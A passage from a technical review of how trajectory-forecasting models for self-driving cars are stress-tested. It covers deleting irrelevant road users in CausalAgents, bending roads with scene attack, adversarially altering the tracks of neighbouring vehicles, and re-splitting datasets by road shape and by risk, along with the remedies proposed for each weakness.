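The nuScenes scores use ten paths and a different horizon, so scores can be compared only within a row. Removing all neighbouring road users raised the error by 24% to 28% on the Waymo data and by 6% to 8% on nuScenes. The claim that forecasting models make no use of neighbours therefore no longer holds for Waymo, and the older result was partly due to the dataset. However, these blanking tests remove neighbours only after training, so some of the increase comes from giving the model unusually empty streets.

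Removing only the unhelpful neighbours improved QEANet's forecasts by more than removing all neighbours worsened them. Jost and colleagues conclude that many surrounding agents reduce accuracy. The evidence for this is much weaker for MTR and EDA, where keeping only the helpful agents reduced the error by less than a centimetre. The method also overstates the benefit of keeping only the helpful agents, because it uses the recorded future to choose them. If each neighbour shifted the forecast at random, about half would appear helpful, and a forecast using only that half would look better than one using the full scene.

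Their comparison of training runs does not depend on that selection. They trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds. The neighbours that helped were mostly the same across repeated forecasts from one trained model, but they differed between the five models almost as much as they would by chance. So two copies of a forecaster with nearly equal benchmark scores may depend on different cars in the same street.

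### How CausalAgents labels and deletes road users

Attribution depends on the model under study, so it cannot establish which agents should matter. For the CausalAgents benchmark, released in 2022, Roelofs and colleagues used human judgements instead. Labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo validation set in a three-dimensional viewer and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driving the ego vehicle, including agents that might plausibly do something the driver had to allow for. The labels cover only influence on the ego vehicle because the cameras and lidar show the scene from its viewpoint.

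Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Labellers were told to include doubtful cases, since the benchmark would later delete every agent that nobody had marked. Most causal agents had all five votes, but 24% had only one. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were causal, and the rest were background agents. Causal agents averaged 28.4 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents, and cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians. Navarro and colleagues later reused the labels in their BackgroundAgents benchmark, which deletes the background agents from the scenarios that have the most of them and then tests forecasters on those scenarios.

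Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents in four ways and measured how each deletion changed the forecast for the ego vehicle. They tested six versions of MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, some trained to forecast only the ego vehicle and some trained on all agents. The table shows the average absolute change in minADE across the six versions, and the share of scenes in which the deletion reduced the error of MultiPath++.

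| Agents deleted | Mean absolute change | Scenes that improve |
|---|---|---|
| All background agents | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many random background agents as there are causal agents | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All agents that stay within 0.1 m of one spot | 0.089 m | 51.0% |
| All causal agents | 0.145 m | 42.7% |

Deleting all the background agents changed the forecasts almost as much as deleting the causal ones, but there are usually several times as many background agents. For the same number of deletions, removing causal agents had nearly three times the effect, so the models partly distinguished between the two groups.

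### Why the average error hides the changes

When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all background agents, the minADE of the MultiPath++ version trained only on the ego vehicle rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, or 5%. The mean absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, which is 37.5% of the original error. Two invented scenes are enough to reproduce these figures:

| | Before deletion | After deletion | Change | Absolute change |
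|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 0.300 m | 0.460 m | +0.160 m | 0.160 m |
| Scene B | 0.452 m | 0.330 m | −0.122 m | 0.122 m |
| Mean | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | +0.019 m | 0.141 m |

The forecast gets worse in scene A and better in scene B, so most of the change cancels out in the ordinary average. The 37.5% figure measures how unstable the forecasts were when, according to the labellers, nothing relevant had changed. It does not mean that the forecasts became 37.5% less accurate.

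The large share of improved scenes fits this interpretation, because if irrelevant agents push the forecast in arbitrary directions, deleting them should move it closer to the recorded path about as often as farther away. In one scene, SceneTransformer originally failed to predict that the ego vehicle would drive straight, perhaps because of a background agent in front of it. After that agent and the other background agents were removed, the model's forecasts included the correct path.

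The change was no more than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but it exceeded a metre in a few and reached as much as 8 metres in some. These large changes matter most for a vehicle in service, but they barely affect the usual scores. The miss rate of MultiPath++ rose from 0.064 to 0.067, and its mean average precision fell from 0.554 to 0.524.

Ranking the models by percentage change can also be misleading. MultiPath++ trained on all agents had the smallest percentage change of the six versions, at 25.1%, but the largest absolute change, at 0.226 metres. Its percentage was low because its original error was high, at 0.900 metres. SceneTransformer trained on the ego vehicle had the smallest absolute change, at 0.067 metres, from an original error of 0.250 metres.

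The overlap metric, which compares the squares that the two sets of predicted paths cross, showed a similar pattern. The forecasts changed least when Roelofs and colleagues deleted a small number of background agents, and much more when they deleted all the background agents or all the causal agents. The metric does not account for speed or probability. If a deletion makes the forecaster predict slight braking instead of steady driving in the same lane, the paths still cross most of the same squares and the overlap stays high. The metric is unrelated to Waymo's overlap rate.

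### Agent dropping, more data and four explanations

Roelofs and colleagues tried to make MultiPath++ more stable by deleting some agents during training. They first did this without the labels, deleting only context agents, which are those the Waymo contest does not require models to forecast. Deleting each context agent with a probability of 0.1 reduced the mean absolute change from 0.226 to 0.209 metres but raised the ordinary minADE from 0.900 to 0.948 metres. Deleting only stationary context agents worked better, probably because fewer of them influence the ego vehicle. This reduced the mean absolute change to 0.183 metres and the minADE to 0.819 metres.

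They then used the human labels for about 30,000 scenes and dropped only background agents. This experiment had a different baseline, and the mean absolute change fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres. As a share of the original error, it fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%, so most of the reduction accompanied a general improvement in accuracy. Using human labels to choose which agents to drop did not clearly work better than dropping stationary agents, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

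Training on more data reduced MultiPath++'s mean absolute change from 0.448 metres (37.0% of its error) with 10% of the Waymo training set to 0.226 metres (25.1%) with the full set. The last fifth of the data lowered the percentage by only about one point, which suggests that collecting more recordings of the same kind would bring slow further progress.

The paper offers four explanations for the instability, with some evidence for each. One is overfitting, where a model learns accidental patterns in its training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Training MultiPath++ well past the point at which its validation error began to rise made it more sensitive to deletions. In one scene, after deletions left the street emptier, the overtrained model predicted that the ego vehicle would slow down.

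The second explanation is distribution shift, which fits the finding that the models were less stable when a larger fraction of the agents was removed. A third is that the models take a shortcut by inferring the road from other agents. After a deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

The last explanation is that several of a model's six paths may cover the same manoeuvre at different speeds, because the training loss requires only one path to be close. Deleting an agent can then change which manoeuvres the six paths cover. In some of the largest failures, one path followed the vehicle's actual turn before the agent was deleted, but none did afterwards.

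These possible causes need different remedies. Training on emptier scenes addresses the shift and perhaps the overfitting, but a forecaster that leaves out the right turn needs a loss function or design that makes it cover more manoeuvres. Roelofs and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes.

### How far the labels and deletions can be trusted

The labels are subjective, as the single-vote agents show, but the voting rule limits the effect of labeling errors. A mistaken vote keeps an irrelevant agent in the scene, which makes the test milder. A stricter rule would have moved about a quarter of the causal agents into the background group, and some of the forecast changes caused by removing them might have been correct. The long recordings also make it less likely that a relevant agent is removed, because an agent counts as causal if it matters at any point in 20 seconds,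 while the models use windows of only 9.1 seconds.

Indirect influence, such as that of the front car in a queue, is a more serious problem because the instructions did not require labellers to trace it. This is one of two criticisms that Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) make of the benchmark in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*.

Rahimi and colleagues also object that people judge agents one at a time, while the test deletes them together. If two pedestrians both block the road, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lets the car drive on. In a crowd simulator, they found that the simulated person under study often moved differently after more than two agents were removed, even though none of those agents had any influence individually. The effect may be smaller in real traffic, because labellers for CausalAgents were told to include everyone who might matter and would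 probably have marked both pedestrians.

It is harder to tell whether the forecasts change because the scenes are unnaturally empty. Deleting fewer background agents reduced the relative change from 37.5% to 16.4% for the MultiPath++ version trained on the ego vehicle, and from 25.7% to 10.6% for Wayformer. Emptiness could explain these reductions, but a forecaster that relied on irrelevant agents would also change less when fewer of them were deleted. The remaining changes of 10% to 16% occurred in scenes that still looked fairly ordinary, so emptiness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training with a 10% chance of dropping each agent does not resolve the question, because it never produces streets as bare as those in the test. A model trained on scenes with all background agents removed would provide the missing comparison.

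### Replies and later models

The simulator gave Rahimi and colleagues something that road recordings cannot: the same scene run again without a chosen agent. They could then compare the true effect of each agent with the effect that a forecaster predicted. For agent i, the true effect Eᵢ is the average distance between the target agent's path in the full scene and its path without i. If ŷ is the predicted path in the full scene and ŷᵢ the prediction without agent i, the average causal error over K neighbours is

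ACE = (1/K) Σᵢ | ‖ŷ − ŷᵢ‖ − Eᵢ |

Across six models, this error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for agents with no influence, between 0.330 and 0.723 for agents with direct influence, and slightly larger for agents with indirect influence. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to irrelevant agents, and that their main weakness is underestimating the influence of relevant ones, especially those at the end of a chain.

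The second part of this conclusion is the stronger one. A model that ignored every neighbour would also have almost no error for irrelevant agents, so the low error rules out large false reactions to single agents but does not show that the model can identify which agents matter. The simulated crowd had only 8 to 18 agents, which followed fixed rules, so the task was easier than forecasting in city traffic. The simulation deleted one agent at a time, so its results do not contradict the larger changes that Roelofs and colleagues saw when they removed dozens.

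Later work has tried to build the distinction into the forecaster. CRiTIC, the model that Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, developed from MTR, has a separate network that estimates whether agent j influences agent i. It expresses the answer as a gate gᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which changes the usual attention sum to

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [gᵢⱼ vⱼ + α(1 − gᵢⱼ) εⱼ]

where εⱼ is random noise and α sets its strength during training. A closed gate replaces information about the neighbour with noise, so the forecaster learns not to depend on it. A further penalty keeps most gates closed. In testing, α is zero and blocked neighbours contribute nothing.

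When all background agents were deleted, the relative change was 21.5% for MTR and 16.0% for CRiTIC with 20% of the links open. With 4% open, CRiTIC's change fell to 9.9%. MTR was less stable but more accurate on average, even after the deletion. Its minADE rose from 0.339 to 0.360 metres, while that of the most stable version of CRiTIC rose from 0.389 to 0.399 metres. Because a model that ignored all other agents would get a perfect stability score, Ahmadi and colleagues recommend also reporting how much social context a forecaster uses.

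Deleting the causal agents as well provides such a check. In their 2022 tests, Roelofs and colleagues found a relative change of 26% to 42% after removing causal agents and 25% to 38% after removing background agents. Jost and colleagues repeated both deletions with newer models. Removing causal agents produced a change of 61.7% for MTR and 72.7% for EDA, while removing background agents produced changes of 12.7% and 17.0%. The newer models responded much more selectively, although they were trained on only a fifth of the Waymo data and under different conditions. The two results for MTR, 21.5% and 12.7%, show how much the training set-up can alter the score.

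A model can respond selectively in this test without using the right agents well. Jost and colleagues compared MTR's attributions with the human labels and found that causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast. Background agents helped or harmed it about as often as chance would predict.

As a remedy, they added a module called a conditional information bottleneck, which limits how much the network passes on about the neighbours. If X₁ stands for the neighbours, X₂ for the target agent's own motion, Y for its future and Z for the compressed description of the neighbours, training minimises

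−I(Y; Z | X₂) + β I(X₁; Z | X₂)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the strength of the compression. The module is meant to keep information that helps predict the future and discard the rest. It reduced the change caused by deleting background agents from 12.7% to 11.6% for MTR and from 17.0% to 14.8% for EDA. It also weakened the response to deleting causal agents, and separately trained copies of the model still disagreed about which neighbours were useful.

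## Experiments that change the road or the behaviour of others

Unlike deleting irrelevant road users, adding a bend to the road ahead of a car should change the forecast, because the car now has to turn. A forecasting model that makes little use of the map will predict a path that runs off the road, so researchers can count failures without knowing exactly what the driver would have done.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) built a test on this idea in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. Later papers call the test "scene attack". They edited recordings from the first Argoverse dataset, using two seconds of history and a three-second forecast.

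### How scene attack bends a road

A program first rotates the map so that the target vehicle is at the origin and faces along the x-axis. It then moves the map points sideways, so that a point at (x, y) goes to

(x, y + f(x − b))

Bahari and colleagues set b to 5 metres and let f be zero for negative values, so the road keeps its shape behind the car and for the first five metres in front of it. The car's past track also stays the same, while other vehicles further ahead move sideways with their lanes.

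The function f can produce three kinds of bend. In a smooth turn, f(x) = α₂x^α₃ for the first α₁ metres, after which the road continues straight. One example in the paper has α₁ = 10, α₂ = 0.002 and α₃ = 3. After 10 metres of turning, this road is 2 metres to the side of its original course and heads away from it at about 31 degrees. A double turn subtracts a second, identical turn that starts later. If the second turn starts 10 metres after the first, the road ends up parallel to its original course and 6 metres to the side. On a ripple road, f(x) = γ₁(1 − cos 2πγ₂x). With γ₁ = 6 and γ₂ = 0.017, the road swings 12 metres to the side and back over 59 metres.

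A car that was driving fast on a straight road might be unable to take such a bend, so the program calculates the highest possible speed,

v = √(μgR)

where R is the radius of the tightest bend, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road, which the test sets at 0.7. For the ripple road above, the tightest radius is 1/(γ₁(2πγ₂)²) = 14.6 metres, so

v = √(0.7 × 9.81 × 14.6) = 10.0 m/s

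or 36 km/h. If the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres per second, the program shrinks its two-second past track from 30 metres to 20. The car then reaches the start of the bend half a second into the forecast. A forecast that continues straight on at the same speed ends 30 metres ahead, where the middle of the lane is now about 11 metres to the side.

The program tries up to 60 versions of the road for each recording and keeps the version where the largest share of predicted points falls off the road. It runs this search separately for each forecaster, so each one is tested on the versions where it does worst.

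### Off-road forecasts on the bent roads

Bahari and colleagues judged one predicted path per scenario, and the table shows the off-road rate for that path. For LaneGCN, they used the most probable path. WIMP and DATF, two other forecasters from 2020, give no probabilities, so for those models the team used the path closest to the true one.

| Forecaster | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all three |
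|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lane follower steers a simple model of a car along the centre of the lane. Its result confirms that a car can drive the bent roads at the speeds in the test. A scenario counts as a failure even if only the last predicted point leaves the road. On average, 23% of LaneGCN's predicted points left the road. When Bahari and colleagues counted predicted collisions with other agents instead, the share rose only from 0.55% to 1.68%.

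To check that roads like the generated ones exist, the researchers searched the public map OpenStreetMap in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They took 20,000 squares of 200 by 200 metres from each place, summarised each one with LaneGCN's map encoder, and retrieved the ten closest matches for a generated road. In all four places, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some real locations and stayed on it at others. Roads of roughly this shape therefore exist and can cause the failure. However, the paper gives no failure rate for the real streets, and OpenStreetMap contains no vehicle tracks to show how drivers approach these bends.

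### Why the forecasts run straight on

Bahari and colleagues found that in most training samples the past track was enough to predict the future one. They hypothesise that the models therefore learned to follow past motion rather than the road, the kind of shortcut described earlier. Scene attack removes the usual connection between past and future tracks by putting a bend after a straight past track. Their hypothesis is compatible with the earlier evidence that the map improves LaneGCN's accuracy, since a forecaster can benefit from a map on ordinary roads and still fail to follow a sharp bend.

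After ten more passes through a mixture of original and generated bent-road scenes, LaneGCN's off-road share fell from 66% to 46%, and its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. On the mildest bends, the share fell only from 8% to 7%. The improvement suggests that LaneGCN left the road partly because its training data lacked such bends. The lane follower never left the road, so the remaining 46% cannot be due to roads that are impossible to follow. But the extra training scenes came from the same three functions as the test scenes, so the gain may not carry over to other unfamiliar layouts, such as roundabouts.

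*Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of past motion more directly by training versions of LaneGCN and MultiPath++ that never received the target vehicle's motion history. Their off-road probability, the total probability of all predicted paths with at least one point off the road, was slightly higher than that of the versions with history. On double turns, it was 68.6% without history and 63.9% with it for LaneGCN, and 73.8% and 67.1% for MultiPath++. This suggests that copying past motion is not the only reason the forecasters went off the road. Hiding the history in half of the training examples also made little difference.

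Giving the network less information about past motion did not lead it to use the map better, so copying past motion is at most part of the explanation. A model without history can still learn that most cars go straight, and if it has rarely trained on sharp bends, it may be unable to convert the lane points into a curved path.

### What a worst-case search can show

The figure of 66% does not mean that LaneGCN fails on 66% of bends. It is the share of recordings for which the search found at least one bend that caused a failure. If a forecaster failed on just 2% of bends, at random, and the search tried 60 bends per recording, it would find a failure in

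1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70%

of recordings. Real failures are not random in this way, because they concentrate on sharper bends and, for these models, on left turns. Even so, the calculation shows how far a worst-case result can be from an average.

LaneGCN's failure rate in Bahari and colleagues' experiments varied widely with the test procedure. The rate fell from 66% of scenarios to between 40% and 45% when they used other search methods. It rose to 81% when they kept the original method but left out scenes that almost no bend could turn into a failure, such as those with a stationary car.

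Testing a forecaster on roads that the search chose for a different forecaster gives a fairer indication. LaneGCN also failed on 44% of the roads where DATF failed, and WIMP failed on 46%. These roads are still difficult, but the search did not select them for weaknesses specific to LaneGCN or WIMP. Both models therefore have a problem with bends in general, not just on a few roads.

The car also approaches the bend in an unusual way. Five metres before a tight bend, most drivers would already have braked, and many would have begun to steer. The program slows the whole past track by the same factor, so the track shows no extra braking before the bend. The speed limit is also the point at which the tyres lose their grip, and drivers normally take bends more slowly. The test therefore removes clues that a forecaster would often have in real traffic. But a forecaster that needs those clues will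 predict the turn later than one that follows the map.

To estimate how often such failures would happen in service, a company would need to know how common these bends are on its routes and how drivers approach them. Scene attack does not provide this information, so it is better suited to finding a weakness and checking whether a new design removes it.

### Later forecasters on bent roads

Researchers have since run the test on newer models. In the preprint *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) averaged the results over different types and strengths of bend instead of keeping the worst. Their off-road metric adds up how far the predicted points lie outside the drivable area and averages this total over all six paths, so it is not a percentage.

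| Forecaster | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, bent | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.68 | 4.16 | 2.73 | 8.89 |
| AutoBot | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.93 | 4.69 |

The metric rose by a factor of 2.4 to 6.1, so the weakness also appears without a worst-case search. Wayformer did worse than the much smaller AutoBot in all four columns, although its minADE on the original scenes was lower on both datasets.

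Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, tested HPTR, a forecaster that uses attention to relate each road user to its nearest map elements. They bent 100 Argoverse 2 scenes with each of the three functions at 18 strengths. The share of HPTR's trajectories that left the road rose from 1.5% to 66.0%. By type of bend, the share was 29.5% for smooth turns, 51.5% for double turns and 61.0% for ripple roads. The overall figure of 66.0% is the same as for LaneGCN four years earlier, although the datasets and forecast horizons differ.

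Traffic simulators that use similar networks to generate vehicle paths can have the same problem. The preprint *Path Diffuser* (2025) reports that its baseline models often produced straight paths on scene-attack maps.

### Tying the forecast to the road

Because min-of-K training corrects only one of the six paths, Rahimi and Alahi added a loss that covers all of them:

off-road loss = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ max(φ(ŝₖ(t)) + m, 0)

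Here φ is the distance from a predicted point to the edge of the drivable area, positive outside and negative inside, and m is a safety margin. The loss discourages off-road predictions but does not rule them out. It reduced Wayformer's off-road metric on bent Argoverse 2 roads from 4.16 to 1.69. On nuScenes, the metric fell only from 8.89 to 7.41.

Hallgarten and colleagues changed the coordinates instead. Their Frenet wrapper finds each sequence of lanes that the target vehicle could follow and describes the scene by distance along the lane centre and distance to either side of it. A curved lane is a straight line in these Frenet coordinates, so a prediction of "straight on" means that the vehicle will follow the lane. An otherwise unchanged forecaster predicts a set of paths for each lane sequence. The wrapper then converts the paths back to ordinary coordinates and selects six by probability,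 dropping near-duplicates. Off-road probability on bent roads fell by more than 90%.

Scene attack is an especially favourable test for this method because the bend almost disappears in lane coordinates, so the forecaster receives a scene much like those in its training data. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the method handles other changes, such as an incorrect map or a driver who ignores the lanes. Most of the remaining off-road paths occurred where the wrapper missed a possible lane, for example because the car had just passed a fork.

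Abouelazm and colleagues use the edges of the road. From the map, their program finds up to six directions the vehicle may legally take and the left and right boundaries of each. At every point along the way, the network chooses only how far to the left or right the path should be:

path point = w · left boundary + (1 − w) · right boundary

with w between 0 and 1. The resulting path stays between the boundaries however unfamiliar the road is. The network also predicts the vehicle's acceleration, and a steering model turns path and acceleration into positions over time. Unlike the Frenet wrapper, this method treats lanes in the same direction as one area, so the model can predict a lane change without switching coordinates.

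The next table compares the methods. The off-road measures differ between studies, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Forecaster and change | Off-road result on bent roads | Average error on original roads |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, more training on bent roads | 66% → 46% of scenarios | 1.35 → 1.35 m, one path |
| Wayformer, off-road loss | 4.16 → 1.69, distance metric | 0.87 → 0.87 m, best of six |
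| LaneGCN, Frenet wrapper | 63.9% → 3.5% of probability, double turn | 0.645 → 0.737 m, best of six |
| MultiPath++, Frenet wrapper | 67.1% → 3.7% of probability, double turn | 0.772 → 0.837 m, best of six |
| HPTR, road boundaries | 66.0% → 1.0% of trajectories | 0.88 → 0.95 m, best of six |

The methods that build the road into the output nearly eliminated off-road forecasts but raised the average error on ordinary roads by 8% to 14%. Some of that increase comes from drivers doing things that this design makes harder to predict. HPTR's steering model also contributes because it cannot reproduce the noise in the recorded tracks.

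A forecast can stay on the road and still be inaccurate. Hallgarten and colleagues also tested a rule that follows the lanes at a few fixed accelerations. Its off-road probability on bent roads was never above 1.1%, but its minADE on the original scenes was 2.41 metres, almost four times that of LaneGCN. Even with the Frenet wrapper, LaneGCN's most probable path ended more than 2 metres from the expected position in 70% of double-turn scenes. The expected position in those scenes is uncertain, because it comes from bending the recorded future along with the road and slowing it down.

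Argoverse 2's validation data includes recordings of real left U-turns, but its training data has none, according to Abouelazm and colleagues. On these U-turns, the boundary method reduced HPTR's minFDE from 20.19 to 3.84 metres. With or without the method, HPTR missed every U-turn by more than 2 metres, so the boundaries prevented very large errors but did not make the forecasts accurate.

All these methods depend on an accurate map. The boundary program failed on 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenarios because of gaps in the map or the drivable area. A forecaster whose predictions must stay on the mapped road cannot predict that a car will turn into an unmapped driveway or swerve onto the verge.

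### Altered tracks of neighbouring vehicles

Other tests leave the road unchanged and alter how a vehicle near the ego vehicle drives. Like scene attack, they look for the worst case, usually by searching for the small change to that vehicle's past track that causes the largest forecast error. Researchers call this an adversarial change.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three forecasters on three datasets, with 100 scenarios from each. They shifted a vehicle's past positions by up to a metre each, which usually keeps a car of normal width within its lane, and limited speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration to the range found in the data. The average forecast error rose by 167% and the error at the end of the forecast by 150%. In 62.2% of tests, the forecast moved by more than half a lane width,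 enough to place the vehicle in the wrong lane.

Even when changes were limited to 0.2 metres, the average error on Apolloscape, a dataset of Chinese city traffic, rose by 86%. Misleading a forecaster for longer was harder. On the same dataset, 53.6% of the shifts exceeded half a lane when the search targeted a single forecast, but only 22% did when one altered track had to keep misleading the forecaster for three seconds. A self-driving vehicle updates its forecasts continually, so the 22% figure is closer to what its planner would have to deal with.

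The most accurate forecaster on normal tracks was not always the most robust. Trajectron++ had the lowest normal error on all three datasets, but FQA, a simpler model, had a lower error on altered tracks in two of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which makes changes to earlier ones ineffective. The preprint *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models at real intersections. All of them had very low errors on unaltered data, but some were more sensitive than others to altered inputs.

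Adding a map to the input made Trajectron++ more robust, probably because the altered track became a smaller part of that input. The map reduced the average error by 22% on normal tracks and by 31% on altered ones. Removing half or all of the surrounding vehicles made no clear difference to the error on altered tracks. Neighbours had larger effects in the deletion experiments, but the target's own track was intact in those.

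In one case, a car beside the self-driving car kept to its lane, but small changes in its movement made the forecaster predict a lane change. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the planner would respond by braking at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its normal limit. Training on randomly altered tracks and smoothing the input reduced errors on altered tracks by 26% on average, but increased errors on normal tracks by 11%.

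### Whether the altered driving is realistic

Zhang and colleagues argue that their altered tracks could occur naturally, because a real car could follow them and some normal tracks have the same frequent changes in acceleration. Using only the variation in acceleration, their detector flagged 88% of altered tracks and 27% of normal ones. These results give the argument mixed support, because altered tracks overlap with ordinary driving but most are noticeably less smooth.

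Limits taken from recorded data can also be too loose. Abouelazm and colleagues found that 28.9% of the recorded trajectories in Argoverse 2 exceed physical limits on acceleration or curvature at some point. These violations come from measurement noise, so an altered track can resemble the data and still be impossible to drive.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in the preprint *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*. They point out that most studies change the past track but score the forecast against the original future. Suppose a car turned left in the recording, and the test alters its past track until the forecaster predicts it will go straight. At its new speed and heading, the car may no longer be able to make the turn. In that case the forecast would be right, but the test would count it as a large error.

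Hallgarten and colleagues raise the related problem that when a car swerves within its lane, it may be reasonable to forecast that it will cross into the opposite lane, even if it did not do so in the recording. A human driver might also leave more room. Such a forecast is harder to judge than an off-road one, because there is no equivalent of the road edge to show that it is wrong.

Schumann and colleagues propose changing a car's past and future motion together. They alter its acceleration and steering instead of its positions, and require the whole track to remain drivable and keep the original manoeuvre, so a car that turned left must still turn left. Under these constraints, the recent forecaster they tested still had significantly higher errors and collision rates, and it sometimes failed to predict a collision that followed. Unrealistic tracks therefore do not account for the whole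 effect, though they may inflate the earlier figures.

*STEP* (2025), a preprint that presents a platform for comparing forecasters, sets similar limits on the altered future, allowing deviations of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre. It could not test one model, FJMP, because the search requires tracing how each input affects the error, which the model's data preparation prevents. Rankings from such tests can therefore leave out models for purely technical reasons.

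A drivable track can still be unrealistic if other road users do not react to it. The preprint *TerrainForge* by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect for edits to the road surface, though it did not test forecasters. Its program adds crests and dips to recorded roads and recalculates how each vehicle would move over them with the same pedal inputs. In 18 recordings, leaving the surrounding vehicles on their original tracks changed the largest error in the gap between the ego vehicle and the car ahead by a median of 1.52 metres for crests and 1.41 metres for dips. Both changes are several times the collision threshold of Navarro and colleagues, and neither accounts for drivers braking or steering differently.

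## Re-splitting recorded traffic by road type, danger and situation

Drivers in a recording were responding to the traffic that was really there, so re-splitting avoids the problem of edited scenes in which road users do not react to the change. Navarro and colleagues note that re-splitting requires no new data and keeps the training and test scenarios in the same format and quality, which is rarely true when a model is tested on another dataset.

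Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) argue in *SafeShift* that large datasets contain few dangerous events, that searching for more on public roads endangers other people, and that simulated drivers may not behave like real ones. They therefore search existing recordings for scenes that were riskier than they look, and keep those scenes out of training.

The simplest re-splits hold out a named manoeuvre. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) removes left turns, right turns and very fast tracks from the first Argoverse training set and tests on them. *Smooth-Trajectron++* (2023) uses a "critical split" of motorway lane changes alongside a random one, on the view that moving into a small gap can be safety-critical. It is easy to tell what such test sets contain, but streets differ in many properties at once, and some researchers have let an algorithm form the groups instead.

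### Holding out clusters of similar roads

In *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) described each of 245,414 recordings from the first Argoverse dataset by 21 numbers, such as the angle through which the lane turns. They reduced the 21 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most across the data. They then used the k-means algorithm to group the resulting points into ten clusters. Seven clusters supplied 143,202 recordings for training and 35,800 for validation. The other three, with 66,412 recordings, formed the unseen set.

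Ye and colleagues plotted the clusters in pairs, found no overlap and took this as a sign that the split had worked. The plots are weaker evidence than they appear, because k-means always divides the plane into separate regions, even when the points form one continuous cloud. Two almost identical bends can end up on opposite sides of a boundary, one in the training set and the other in the test set.

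To make forecasters less sensitive to road shape, they rewrote all positions in Frenet coordinates, the lane-based description that also underlies the wrapper of Hallgarten and colleagues. Their version, Frenet+, first chooses one lane centre as a reference. For every candidate lane it computes

closeness = 1 / (average distance from the past track to the lane centre)

shape match = 1 / (the same average after moving the lane centre onto the car's current position)

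and it keeps the lane with the largest sum. Each position then becomes a pair (s, d), the distances along that lane centre and to one side of it. Suppose a car drives 30 metres along the middle of its lane. On a straight road it ends at (30, 0) in ordinary coordinates, and on a bend with a radius of 50 metres at about (28.2, 8.7). In Frenet coordinates it ends at (30, 0) both times, so a forecaster that has trained only on straight roads receives a familiar track.

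Map files store lane centres as chains of short straight pieces. A point on the outside of a kink between two pieces has no perpendicular projection onto either one, so Frenet+ assigns it to the kink. This adds an average error of less than a tenth of a millimetre when the forecast is converted back.

Ye and colleagues trained five forecasters with and without Frenet+. The table gives minFDE in metres for a three-second forecast.

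| Forecaster | Seen | Unseen | Rise | Seen, Frenet+ | Unseen, Frenet+ | Rise, Frenet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 | 3.75 | 170% | 1.72 | 2.02 | 18% |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 | 4.73 | 7% | 4.43 | 4.45 | 1% |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 12% | 1.13 | 1.15 | 2% |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 5% | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2% |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 15% | 1.24 | 1.26 | 2% |

The nearest-neighbour method forecasts by looking up similar recorded tracks, so it fails badly when the training data contains nothing similar. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, seems stable mainly because it already did poorly on the seen clusters, with a miss rate of 65%. Of the stronger models, LaneGCN's performance dropped the least, which Ye and colleagues attribute to its detailed information about how lane centres lie relative to one another. Yet the same model's forecasts left the road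 in 66% of scene-attack recordings. The unfamiliar real roads in this dataset are evidently much milder than bends chosen to cause a failure, though the two tests also measure different things.

The Frenet+ results partly make up for the lack of a comparison model trained on the unseen clusters. With Frenet+ coordinates, HiVT's error fell from 1.38 to 1.26 metres on the unseen recordings and rose slightly on the seen ones. About 70% of the original rise in error on unseen recordings therefore disappeared without any change to the test scenes, so that part cannot have come from the scenes being harder for every forecaster. The most likely cause is unfamiliar road shape, which the coordinates remove.

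Frenet+ picks its reference lane from the past track alone. As a car approaches a fork, its past track may fit the straight lane and the turning lane about equally well, and if Frenet+ picks the wrong one, an ordinary turn looks like a drift out of the lane. Hallgarten and colleagues' wrapper avoids this by making forecasts for every lane sequence the car could follow.

### How SafeShift scores risk

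SafeShift (preprint 2023, conference paper 2024) ranks scenarios by risk rather than clustering them by road, since unusual roads are not necessarily dangerous. Each of its features describes either one agent or a pair of agents.

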